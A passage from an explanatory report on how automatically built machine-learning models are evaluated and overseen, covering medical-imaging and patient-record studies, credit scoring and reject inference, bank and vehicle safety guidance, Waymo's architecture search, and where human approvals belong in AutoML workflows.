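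On the same assumption, a lower threshold would have helped. The average precision for fractures alone was 0.972, which, with 13 fractures, means the model could have detected all of them with about seven false alarms at most. Missing a fracture usually does more harm than a second look at a healthy bone, so a hospital would probably want a threshold well below 0.50. It should choose that threshold using the validation images, not the test images.

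The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, not for leakage. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so nobody can tell whether X-rays of the same person appear in both the training and the test images. The dataset also doesn't record which part of the body each image shows. If most of the fractures were in wrists and most of the healthy bones were in knees, the model could score well by telling wrists from knees. Bachir and colleagues conclude that the method is technically feasible but that the model is unsuitable for diagnosis.

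### Larger test sets with the same problem

Largely the same team then used bigger datasets. In Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026), *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, the platform used 9,540 photographs of the retina, 954 of them for testing, to build a model that recognises glaucoma needing referral to a specialist. The model correctly identified 91% of the glaucoma cases and 94% of the others. But the team had split the data by image, so photographs of the same patient, or even the same eye, could be in both the training and test data.

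Half of the photographs showed glaucoma, far more than in any screening programme. At that proportion, about 94% of the model's alarms would be correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 people screened had glaucoma that needed a specialist, the same error rates would produce about 18 correct alarms and 59 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct.

In Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026), *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, the model labelled all 200 test images correctly with one of five rare brain diseases. The team had removed 12 duplicate files, but neighbouring slices from one MRI examination can also look almost alike, and the dataset doesn't record which slices belong to the same patient. The published confidence interval, 98.2% to 100%, treats the 200 images as independent. If they came from 20 patients, and the model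 always got either all or none of a patient's slices right, the interval would start at 83%. If the same patients were also in the training data, the result would be very weak evidence of how well the model works on new patients.

The task was also much easier than a diagnosis. Every image showed one of the five diseases, so the model never had to recognise a healthy brain or any other disease. The people who prepared the dataset had kept only the 400 images of each disease with the best contrast, sharpness and brightness.

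Another Vertex AI study, *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs*, reports eight errors that nobody could examine, because the researchers hadn't kept the individual predictions. Anyone who tests a model on a code-free platform should save the prediction for every case, along with an anonymous patient number. Without this record, a reviewer can't recalculate the scores or check whether the errors have a common cause.

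### Separating patients by hand

Shenoy, Samra and colleagues (2026), working at a hospital in Leicester, England, avoided the problem of overlapping patients. Their paper, *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*, is about papilledema, a swelling where the optic nerve enters the eye. It results from raised pressure in the skull, which can be a sign of a brain tumour. Optic disc drusen, which are deposits in the nerve, can look similar, and a doctor who confuses the two may order an unnecessary lumbar puncture.

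The team collected 813 images from 289 patients: 135 with papilledema, 85 with drusen and 69 with neither. They randomly assigned 80% of the patients to training and the rest to testing, so that no patient appeared in both sets. They chose Amazon Rekognition, Google Vertex and Medic Mind partly because these platforms let users set the split. On each platform they built one model to separate severe papilledema from milder cases and another to tell papilledema, drusen and normal eyes apart.

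| Platform | Severity: AUROC | Severity: precision | Severity: recall | Severity: F1 | Diagnosis: average AUROC | Diagnosis: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Google | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Medic Mind | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The table uses the AUROC figures from the body of the paper. The abstract gives Amazon's AUROC for severity as 0.90, but the body gives 0.94. The abstract also gives 0.90 for diagnosis, which matches the body's figure for recognising papilledema alone, so someone may have entered the same number twice.

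Amazon's and Medic Mind's models have the same F1 score for severity but make opposite errors. Amazon's model found 92% of the severe cases, but nearly a third of its severe labels were wrong. Every case that Medic Mind's model labelled severe was severe, but it missed 35% of the severe cases. Doctors use severity to decide how urgently to treat, so most would probably prefer Amazon's errors. In the diagnosis task, the Amazon and Google models each misclassified 2 of 65 papilledema images as normal, and Medic Mind's misclassified 6.

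These results are a more credible guide to performance on new patients than those from the Vertex AI studies that did not split their data by patient, but they come from one hospital. The 65 papilledema images probably come from only about 27 patients. The team also compared three platforms on the same test set, so the best platform's scores are likely to be slightly too high.

Image quality could be worse elsewhere, too. Shenoy and colleagues cite two studies of BONSAI, a hand-built system that detects papilledema in ordinary photographs of the retina. Its original validation included 15,846 photographs and excluded 153 as ungradable. When nurses and students took the photographs in an emergency department, without widening the pupils, researchers excluded 463 of 1,291 patients. The Leicester team used infrared images, which don't require wide pupils, and few were unusable. Only a test in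 another clinic would show whether few would be unusable there too.

### AutoPrognosis and models for patient records

AutoPrognosis is an AutoML program for predicting patients' outcomes from their records. It uses Bayesian optimisation to search thousands of pipelines, each of which fills in missing values, processes the features, fits a model and adjusts the predicted probabilities. It then combines the pipelines into a weighted average. *AutoPrognosis 2.0* (Imrie, Cebere and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source version for healthcare professionals.

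The largest test is in Alaa, Bolton and colleagues (2019), *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction using automated machine learning*. It used data from 423,604 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, of whom 4,801 developed cardiovascular disease within five years. The test compared automated machine learning with the Framingham score, an established method that uses seven facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and with Cox regression, a standard statistical method for predicting when an event will happen.

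| Model | Variables available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham score | 7 | 0.724 |
| Cox regression | 7 | 0.734 |
| AutoPrognosis | 7 | 0.744 |
| Cox regression | 473 | 0.758 |
| Gradient boosting, tuned by grid search | 473 | 0.769 |
| AutoPrognosis | 473 | 0.774 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional variables. Giving AutoPrognosis all 473 variables instead of seven raised its AUROC by 0.030, while replacing Cox regression with AutoPrognosis raised it by 0.010 to 0.016. The AUROC of AutoPrognosis was only 0.005 higher than that of a single well-tuned method. Alaa and colleagues also conclude that the extra information mattered more than the complexity of the model. Some of this information is easy to collect, such as how fast people say they usually walk.

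The gain over the Framingham score could still matter to patients. At a risk threshold of 7.5%, AutoPrognosis identified 3,357 of the 4,801 people who became ill, 368 more than the Framingham score did. It also raised fewer false alarms, as the published precision figures imply that it flagged about 130,000 people, compared with about 200,000 for the Framingham score.

The paper's title calls the study prospective, but this describes how UK Biobank collected its data. Alaa and colleagues tested AutoPrognosis by cross-validation. This favours AutoPrognosis in one respect, because it was trained on the same population it was tested on, while the Framingham score was developed on American patients and so was being validated externally. Fitting a Cox model to the British data with the same seven variables as the Framingham score accounted for 0.010 of the 0.050 difference. Alaa and colleagues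 couldn't compare AutoPrognosis with the risk score British doctors usually use, because the cholesterol measurements it needs weren't yet available.

The evidence on calibration is weak. Alaa and colleagues call the model well calibrated and cite a Brier score of 0.0121. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting the average five-year risk of 1.1% for everyone would score slightly better, at about 0.0112. Only 2.6% of the people above the 7.5% threshold became ill within five years. If the threshold refers to risk over a longer period, that could explain part of the gap between 2.6% and 7.5%. A hospital would still need a calibration plot before using the predicted risks.

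AutoPrognosis hasn't always performed best. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues list a 2022 study by Vagliano and colleagues in which it had an AUROC of 0.75 and logistic regression had 0.76. In a second comparison in that study, AutoPrognosis had 0.76 and logistic regression had 0.78. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two methods performed about equally well.

### Automation against modelling by hand

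Other studies of patient records also found that automation matched manual work. *Physician-Friendly Machine Learning* compared auto-sklearn with a graduate student on two heart-disease datasets. Accuracy was similar, but the student spent about 400 hours and auto-sklearn about 30 minutes per dataset.

Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, predicted which of 2,604 elderly patients would die within a year of breaking a hip. They tuned ten types of model by hand. They also asked ChatGPT to write code for an AutoML tool called TPOT, and ran the code unchanged. On the internal test, the best hand-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.846, the automated one 0.844, and ordinary logistic regression 0.838, so both approaches gained little from their greater complexity.

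The result is limited evidence about clinicians working alone, because experts had already checked the meaning of the variables and the researchers wrote the prompt to reproduce their own method. The features included the length of the operation and the time in the recovery room, so a doctor can't use such a model to decide how to prepare a patient for surgery, though it might help to plan care afterwards.

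### What the reviews found

Thirunavukarasu and colleagues searched the medical literature up to July 2022 and found 82 studies that used 26 AutoML platforms. AutoML had the highest AUROC in 28 of 37 comparisons with other methods, but the highest F1 in only 11 of 26. Only 12 studies had both a comparison and confidence intervals. In those, AutoML had a significantly better AUROC in 6 of 17 comparisons and never had the lowest score.

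The studies' conclusions were more favourable to AutoML than their data. Of the 57 that compared AutoML with conventional methods in their discussion, 28 concluded that it was better, 29 that it was comparable and none that it was worse. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues judged that the data supported 11 of the 28 claims that it was better and 16 of the 29 that it was comparable.

The review also scored each study against a 27-item checklist for reporting early clinical tests of AI. The median score was 14 and the highest was 19. None of the 82 studies met the items on ethics, patient involvement, or safety and errors in the results. These scores measure the quality of the reporting rather than of the models, but a hospital can't judge a model's safety from a paper that doesn't discuss the model's errors.

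According to the full text, AutoPrognosis was the strongest platform on structured data, such as tables of patient records, and Amazon Rekognition was the strongest on unstructured data, such as images. The abstract reverses the two by mistake, which could mislead a buyer, because Rekognition can't process tables. The evidence for both rankings is thin, since only five studies compared platforms on the same task, and AutoPrognosis was compared only with TPOT.

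A newer review, *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* (Castonguay, Hegg-Deloye and colleagues, 2026), found little improvement. It looked for studies that used AutoML to predict type 2 diabetes. Of the 13 studies included, two used fully automated pipelines, one was semi-automated and ten relied mostly on manual work. The review is therefore better evidence about diabetes models in general than about AutoML.

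Few of the 13 studies included external or prospective validation, and performance sometimes fell in those that did. The studies rarely reported calibration, and none shared its full code. AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, and the highest values were more common in studies with a high risk of bias. Some of those high values also came from easier or different tasks, such as predicting who would keep using a diabetes prevention app.

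Some recent AutoML studies report more than a single AUROC. *Development of an automated machine learning-based prognostic prediction model*, on septic shock, gives calibration results and a decision curve along with an AUROC of 0.891. The curve covers thresholds from 1% to 99%, so doctors would need to know which part of that range applies to their decision. *Development of a predictive model using automated machine learning*, on drug-resistant infections, reports an AUROC of 0.925 in training and 0.894 in what it calls external validation. Before accepting that label in any paper, a reader should check that the test patients came from another hospital or a later period rather than from a random split of the same records.

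### How far automatically built models have got

At least one AutoML model has been tested on clearly external data. *T2-FLAIR digital subtraction radiomics versus neuroradiologist visual assessment* used AutoGluon to distinguish types of brain tumour. The researchers trained the model on 155 patients from one collection and tested it on 38 from another, whom they had kept out of every step of development. They also compared it with a neuroradiologist. With 38 patients, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

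| Model | Built with | Test data | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | Vertex AI | 42 images, patients unknown | Internal |
| Glaucoma | Vertex AI | 954 images, patients not separated | Internal |
| Rare brain diseases | Vertex AI | 200 images, patients unknown | Internal |
| Papilledema | Three platforms | About 58 patients | Internal |
| Death after hip fracture | ChatGPT and TPOT | About 520 patients | Internal |
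| Cardiovascular disease | AutoPrognosis | 423,604 people, by cross-validation | Internal, with a comparison with current practice |
| Brain tumours | AutoGluon | 38 patients | External, with a comparison with a specialist |
| Stomach disease | Hand-written code | 522 examinations | Prospective |

Three searches of PubMed, the main database of medical research, found no prospective or randomised trial of a model built with AutoML. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a trial may exist, perhaps in a paper that doesn't mention AutoML. The lack of trials doesn't mean that these models would fail, because trials are expensive and many of the studies set out only to show that a doctor could build a model. But according to *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning*, a model that a doctor wants to use on patients must meet the same regulatory standards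 as any other clinical AI.

A hospital could begin with a cheaper prospective test, running the model on new patients without showing doctors the predictions, then comparing those predictions with what happened. If 2% of patients die and the model flags about three quarters of them, the hospital would need about 3,500 patients, including about 70 who die, to measure that share to within ten percentage points. The test would show whether the predictions are accurate in daily use and whether the data arrive in time. To find out whether the warnings save lives, the hospital would still need a trial in which doctors act on them.

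## Testing in lending and in driverless cars

In both lending and driving, a model can score well on stored records and still do badly in use. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital eventually learns what happened to every patient, including those its model rated as safe. A driverless car's mistakes change the situation it must handle next.

### Comparisons on loan data

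The traditional hand-built model in lending is a scorecard. An analyst picks facts about the applicant and assigns points for each, usually by logistic regression, and the lender uses the total to decide the application. There is little public evidence on how AutoML compares with a bank's own scorecard, partly because banks keep their loan records private.

*4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on an open-source modelling app, includes an automated search on a credit problem with imaginary applicants. The data cover 250 people, with income, debt and credit score as the only features. A lightly tuned random forest reached an AUROC of 0.996 on the 51 people in the test set. Judging from the published Brier scores, about 15 of them defaulted, so the forest misordered only about two of the 540 possible pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. The app then tuned ten configurations and selected one by cross-validation.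 On the test set, the selected configuration was statistically tied with the other nine. A test set of 51 people is too small to show whether the ten are equally good, but a bank with this result would have no evidence against choosing the simplest.

*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) used real car loans, though its model did not come from AutoML. It compared a machine-learning model with a bank's existing one by having each pick out the riskiest fifth of customers:

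| Among the 85,967 riskiest customers | Bank's model | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 4,748 | 5,157 |
| Repaid | 81,219 | 80,810 |

The new model found 409 more defaulters, an improvement of about 9%. But 94% of the customers it rated riskiest repaid, so a bank would probably charge them more interest instead of refusing them all. To set the interest rate, the bank needs calibrated probabilities. This model can't provide them because the developers gave the two outcomes different weights in training, which distorts the predicted risks. The model is therefore suitable only for ranking customers by risk.

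Better evidence may be coming. *PaMIR* (2026) is an open benchmark of public credit-default datasets, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares the newer models that need no training. A bank would still have to repeat any comparison on its own loans, since Kim and colleagues found that the top performers on public data did worse than an untuned random forest on SAP's business tables.

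### The applicants nobody lent to

All these datasets show repayment only for granted loans. Reject inference is the attempt to estimate how the refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender. It lends to all 600 who have a steady job. Of the 400 who don't, it lends only to 40 whom a loan officer picked because they had large savings. The lender's records don't include savings.

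| Applicants | Number | Would default | Lender sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, granted | 600 | 30 (5%) | Yes |
| No steady job, granted | 40 | 2 (5%) | Yes |
| No steady job, refused | 360 | 72 (20%) | No |

In the 640 loans, people with and without a steady job default equally often, so a search will find that the job column adds nothing. The model will look well calibrated on any test set the lender draws from those loans. If the lender trusts the model and approves 1,000 similar applicants, it will expect 50 defaults and get 104. Nested cross-validation and a locked test set can't reveal the problem, because every part of the data has the same gap.

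One common shortcut is to have the model predict the outcomes of the refused applicants, add these predictions to the training data and fit the model again. Here that would add 18 defaults instead of 72, so the refitted model would repeat the original mistake. Another method gives extra weight to borrowers who resemble the refused applicants. Each of the 40 borrowers without a steady job would then stand for ten applicants, and the lender would estimate 20 defaults among all 400 instead of the true 74. Weighting works only if the records contain the information the loan officer used to decide. Credit bureaus can sometimes show whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender, but those records cover only the people that lender accepted.

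The most reliable remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the lender would normally refuse. If it lent to 50 of the 360, about ten would default. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate would then run from 11% to 33%, which rules out 5%. The extra defaults would cost the lender money, so it would probably keep the loans small.

A lender can also restrict the model to applicants like those it has data on. The developers of the car-loan model used only customers whose FICO score (a common American credit score) was above 660, and advise using the model only in that range. The restriction helps, but even within that range, the bank had selected its customers.

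### What US supervisors ask of a bank's models

American bank supervisors long relied on SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). They also rescinded related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

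The new guidance is less demanding of banks. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not complying. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The consultancy Management Solutions notes in *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* that the three components of validation remain from 2011. Validators assess whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the model's purpose (conceptual soundness), compare its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis), and check that it keeps working as customers and markets change (ongoing monitoring). Banks should also subject models to "effective challenge", or criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and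 senior enough to get the model changed.

The guidance covers conventional AI models, so it applies to an ensemble of boosted trees, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. If a language-model agent wrote the code for that ensemble, the guidance would presumably still cover the ensemble but not the agent, though it doesn't discuss this case.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, and in it the OCC (2026) suggests judging a system more by the consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. State agencies, which supervise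 about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### Whether an automatic ensemble can pass validation

Suppose a bank's search returns a weighted average of three models, made up of 60% boosted trees, 30% neural network and 10% logistic regression. Outcomes analysis and monitoring need only predictions and outcomes, so they are no harder for this model than for a scorecard. The main obstacle is time, since it can take three years to learn the outcome of a three-year loan. The guidance mentions out-of-time testing, in which a bank might train on loans from before 2022 and test on loans from 2022. A platform's default random split doesn't provide this, so the bank has to set aside the later loans itself.

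Conceptual soundness is harder to show. The only reason for giving the neural network a weight of 30% is that this weight gave the best validation score, which is no reason to expect the ensemble to stay accurate in a recession. Where theory is impractical, the guidance allows validators to use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Validators can also examine the choices people made before the search began, such as the definition of default and the list of permitted features.

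Software can't provide the independent challenge by itself. A nested cross-validation score corrects for luck in the search, but it is calculated from the same loans and the same definition of default, so any mistake in them carries over into the score. The reviewer doesn't have to work in a separate department, because under the guidance the rigour of the review matters more than the reviewer's place in the organisation.

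An ensemble can therefore pass if the bank has kept the search logs and records of the later loans. It would be harder for a model from a code-free platform to pass. The guidance accepts that vendors may withhold code and data, but still recommends that banks understand how a purchased model works and what data went into it.

### Reasons for a refusal

A lender using an accurate, well-validated model can still break the law if it can't explain its refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires in its official interpretation that these reasons accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor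 counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

A lender can't tick the closest reason on a standard form if that reason is inaccurate. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references", according to the text of Regulation B reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, although the CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance on this duty. Its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) described the reasons as a way for people to correct mistakes and improve their credit. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025 (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025), along with a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*).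 But the NCLC, a consumer-law centre, notes that the bureau did not dispute the content of the documents it withdrew. The bureau then amended Regulation B, effective July 2026, to end liability for neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three areas of change, and notices of refusal are not among them.

To see whether an ensemble can supply reasons, imagine a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. It compares a refused applicant with a typical approved one. The two differ only in debt and credit history, and the lender runs the ensemble on all four combinations:

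| Debt | Credit history | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 4% |
| High | Typical | 6% |
| Typical | Short | 5% |
| High | Short | 14% |

Shapley values, a common way to divide a prediction among features, average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be changed. High debt adds 2 points if the lender changes it first and 9 if it changes it second, so its share is 5.5 points. Short history adds 1 point if changed first and 8 if changed second, so its share is 4.5. Together they account for the whole 10-point difference, and the lender can name both in the letter.

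If an ensemble takes a weighted average of its models' predictions, its Shapley values are the same weighted average of the models' own Shapley values. Combining models this way therefore takes more computation but doesn't otherwise make the values harder to calculate. Some AutoML systems instead feed the predictions into another model, and the lender then has to calculate the values for the complete pipeline.

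Features that a program invents are a bigger problem. If a search has compressed 30 columns into a few numerical components, the factor the model scored may be "component 7", which means nothing to the applicant. A lender can avoid this by allowing only features that it could name in a letter to the applicant.

Different methods of explanation can also give conflicting results. In the credit example from *4Cast Lab*, five measures ranked the importance of just three features, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those measures describe the model as a whole, but explanations of single decisions can also conflict. A lender should choose its method and its comparison applicant in advance, then test the reasons by changing the named factors and running the model again. In the example above, correcting either debt or credit history brings the risk below 10%. If the applicant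 were still refused after every named factor was corrected, the letter would be incomplete.

### Waymo's search for faster networks

In a driverless car, a network has to be fast as well as accurate. Waymo's *AutoML* (2019) explains how the company and Google used architecture search on lidar data. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and the network had to label each point in a scan as part of an object such as a car, pedestrian or tree. Most networks on Waymo's cars produced a result in under 10 milliseconds.

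The team first took cells that Google's programs had designed for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and tried hundreds of combinations of them on the lidar task. Some of the resulting networks were faster than the hand-built ones at similar quality, and others were more accurate at similar speed. The method also worked on two traffic-lane tasks, and Waymo put three of the new networks on its cars.

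The team then searched for designs from scratch. Training one candidate took several days, so they built a reduced version of the task on which training took hours. They had to try several versions before finding one on which the best designs also did well on the full task. Using random search, reinforcement learning and other strategies, they tried more than 10,000 designs in two weeks, which would have taken over a year on the full task. Some of the resulting networks were 20–30% faster than the earlier ones at the same quality, and others made 8–10% fewer errors at the same speed.

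If the earlier network took 10 milliseconds, the faster one saved two or three. A car at motorway speed (30 metres per second) travels 6 to 9 centimetres in that time. The saving may matter more because it frees computing power for other networks. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because Waymo doesn't give the starting error rate. It also doesn't say whether the corrected errors involved pedestrians or trees, or whether it tested the winning networks on data the search hadn't used.

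A few months later, *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) described a project with DeepMind that used an evolution-inspired method to train Waymo's networks. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither is evidence of which networks the cars use in 2026. Waymo's account of its architecture search also lacks a comparison that an independent evaluator would want, between a network found by search and a hand-designed one in the same car on the same roads.

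### Recorded scans and real roads

The error rate on recorded scans can be low even when a system makes the mistakes that matter most, just as accuracy can be high when a model misses rare deaths. If 50 of a scan's 100,000 points belong to a pedestrian, mislabelling all 50 raises the error rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

The recording also can't show what would happen after the new network makes a mistake, because the recorded car's path is fixed. On a real road, the car might brake late, which would change its position and everything its sensors pick up afterwards. Or the mistake might do no harm, because the network recognises the pedestrian in the next scan or a camera picks them up. A simulator can show these consequences safely, but only as realistically as its developers have modelled other road users.

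Driving on public roads is the most realistic test, but serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very long distance. If a fleet has had no serious crashes, the upper 95% confidence limit on its crash rate is about three divided by the distance driven, so showing a rate below one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a serious crash. A company that installs a newly designed network halfway through can't simply count the earlier miles as evidence for it. A good crash record also reflects the whole vehicle, including its maps, brakes and planning software, so it wouldn't show that the architecture search had helped.

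### Safety standards for the learned parts

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. BSI, the British standards body, says it is meant to be used with two existing standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera.

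Under ISO/PAS 8800, a developer sets safety requirements for what the network does, checks that the data are good and complete enough, and adds safeguards for when the network fails. The developer then uses the test results to argue that the whole system is safe. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies this framework to a network that detects objects.

The specification covers a learned component whether a person or a program designed it. But ISO states that the specification gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. A search program with a neural network as its controller, like Google's original one, is such a tool. A carmaker therefore has guidance on testing the network that a search produces, but would have to justify the search itself without specific guidance. For a search like Waymo's, that would include showing that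 the reduced task ranks designs in nearly the same order as the full one.

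## Placing human review and assigning responsibility

Safety standards and banking guidance call for someone to check an automatically built model, but the organisation still has to decide when to do this, who does it and who is responsible for the result. Automation saves little time if a person must approve every step, but a review of only the finished model comes after the worst mistakes have been made.

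### Where work should wait for approval

The best places to require approval are just before steps that are hard to undo, such as showing the team a test score or letting doctors treat patients based on a prediction. A bad range of hyperparameters is easier to correct, because the team can run the search again and loses only some computing time. The start of the search is also a good place to require approval, because leakage checks work best before anyone has a score to defend.

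For the hospital's early-warning model, that gives four approvals:

| Approval needed before | Who approves | Evidence | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone prepares data | A doctor who will use the predictions | The outcome, the prediction time, the patients covered, the action a warning triggers and the cost of each kind of error | Nobody can say what a doctor would do differently after a warning |
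| The search starts | A data scientist, with someone who knows how staff fill in the records | When each column becomes available, how the split matches the intended use, and the number of deaths in each part | Nobody can explain where a column comes from |
| Anyone opens the test set | A data scientist who didn't build the model | The log of all candidates, the result of a simple model on the same validation data, and the chosen threshold | The log is missing abandoned searches |
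| Doctors see predictions | A senior clinician with the power to say no | Test results with confidence intervals, calibration, a comparison with current practice and a trial run that doctors didn't see | Nobody has the job of switching the model off |

The reviewer has to approve the final candidate before the test, because any change they asked for afterwards would require new test data.

Not every model needs this much attention. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys write in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (2022) that people may tolerate disliking 40% of the songs a program recommends, while a false-positive rate of 20% would be terrible for criminal convictions. A small team may have to give one person two of these jobs, but the person who built the model shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

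### Approving, supervising and auditing

A person can also be involved between these points. Under step-by-step approval, work stops at each step until someone approves it. Under supervision, work continues by default while someone watches and can stop it. In an audit, someone examines the records afterwards.

Asking a person to approve every step quickly becomes impractical, and most reviewers would start approving steps without reading them long before they finished. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* divides data-science work into 10 stages and 43 sub-tasks. Approving every sub-task once, at ten minutes each, takes about seven hours. If an agent then revises its pipeline 50 times and changes five things each time, the reviewer has another 250 decisions to make, which would take about 42 hours at the same rate.

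Human supervision suits the search itself, where a mistake mostly wastes computing time. File permissions protect the test set better than supervision does, because an agent can read a file faster than anyone can react. A spending limit is likewise a better way to control the computing bill.

Audits suit an organisation with many similar, low-stakes models, and they can show whether the approvals are working. But they come too late for the people a bad model has already affected, and a small sample can easily miss a problem. If 5% of a company's models have a leak and an auditor checks 20 at random, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 has one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence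 is low.

The right mixture also depends on how autonomous the system is. Khuat and colleagues explain that people configured and steered the search in the semi-automated tools of the early 2020s, so they reviewed much of the work as they went along. The paper then imagines software that does everything except define the problem, which would leave people to define it and validate the result. In the more distant future, it imagines open-ended systems that set their own sub-problems. For example, an investor might ask only for more money, and the system would decide which markets to forecast. Khuat and colleagues expect people to need real-time monitoring, emergency controls and independent audits for these systems.

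Today's modelling agents generally solve problems that someone else has defined, although some also turn a vague goal into a prediction task. For these agents, the approvals of the task and the release matter most. Khuat and colleagues also describe how, as a system becomes more reliable, its operators know less about what it is doing and find it harder to take over. This is a good reason to have fixed approval points. People will stop paying attention to an agent that is nearly always right, but having to sign for a list of columns at least gives them a reason to read it.

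### Where users stepped back in

Professional users were already choosing where to intervene before modelling agents became common. In *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work. The interviews ran from October 2019 to March 2020. These users did about 80% of data-preparation tasks by hand, and preparation took roughly half their time. Six said they went back to building models manually for critical projects because they had to be able to justify how they arrived at the model.

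Seeing inside the tool didn't solve this. One researcher gave an AutoML tool five out of five for visibility because it logged every run and displayed every network it designed. But the researcher couldn't make sense of the connections in those networks and wouldn't approve one for production. Xin and colleagues conclude that people come to trust a model by working on it rather than by watching the software work.

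Some of the distrust came from experience. One user's platform reported 94% accuracy, but the model did far worse when the user's team tried it, and they eventually gave up on AutoML. Another user said that their tool detected leakage only when a column correlated about 99.99% with the outcome. Such a check would catch a column that copies the outcome but miss one whose values doctors merely tend to change when a patient is dying.

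Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users between May and July 2022. Two of them described AutoML as a "double black-box", meaning that an opaque process has chosen an opaque model. The two kinds of opacity need different remedies. If a search picks a logistic regression, a reviewer can read its coefficients but may not know how many candidates it beat, or whether the search used the test data. If a colleague picks a neural network by hand, the reviewer can't follow its calculations but can ask the colleague why they chose it. With an AutoML neural network, the reviewer can neither read the model nor ask a colleague why it was chosen. A chart of the most important features helps explain only the model, not the search. It can show that the model relies on creatinine, but not that the model beat 10,000 others by luck.

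Some of Sun's participants worked around the problem by watching how the training and validation scores changed during the search, or by comparing samples from several searches. A software engineer in finance ran new credit models alongside the old one and investigated when the scores differed a lot. This check is easy to run and would catch a sudden fault. However, it would miss any mistake the two models share, and it can make people suspect a new model that has corrected the old one's mistakes.

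For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 people. Eight actively used AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but had no plans to use it. Several feared that untrained colleagues would make serious mistakes without noticing, and one wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. Another participant thought that a person could tell when a forecast was clearly wrong, but others doubted that an ordinary analyst would know how to fix it. So an organisation that relies on analysts to report problems also needs someone who can fix them.

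In the same interviews, however, one participant who saw plenty of room for people in the process said that their industry was cutting out manual steps wherever it could. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland recommend "cruise control" for most of the work, in which people set the direction and oversee the system without guiding each step.

All three studies are small, and they recruited many of their participants through personal contacts. They also record what people did and believed but don't measure whether going back to manual work produced better models. One biomedical researcher in Xin's study sometimes got a better result by limiting the search to elastic net, but at other times AutoML found good models that she would never have tried.

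### How well reviewers catch mistakes

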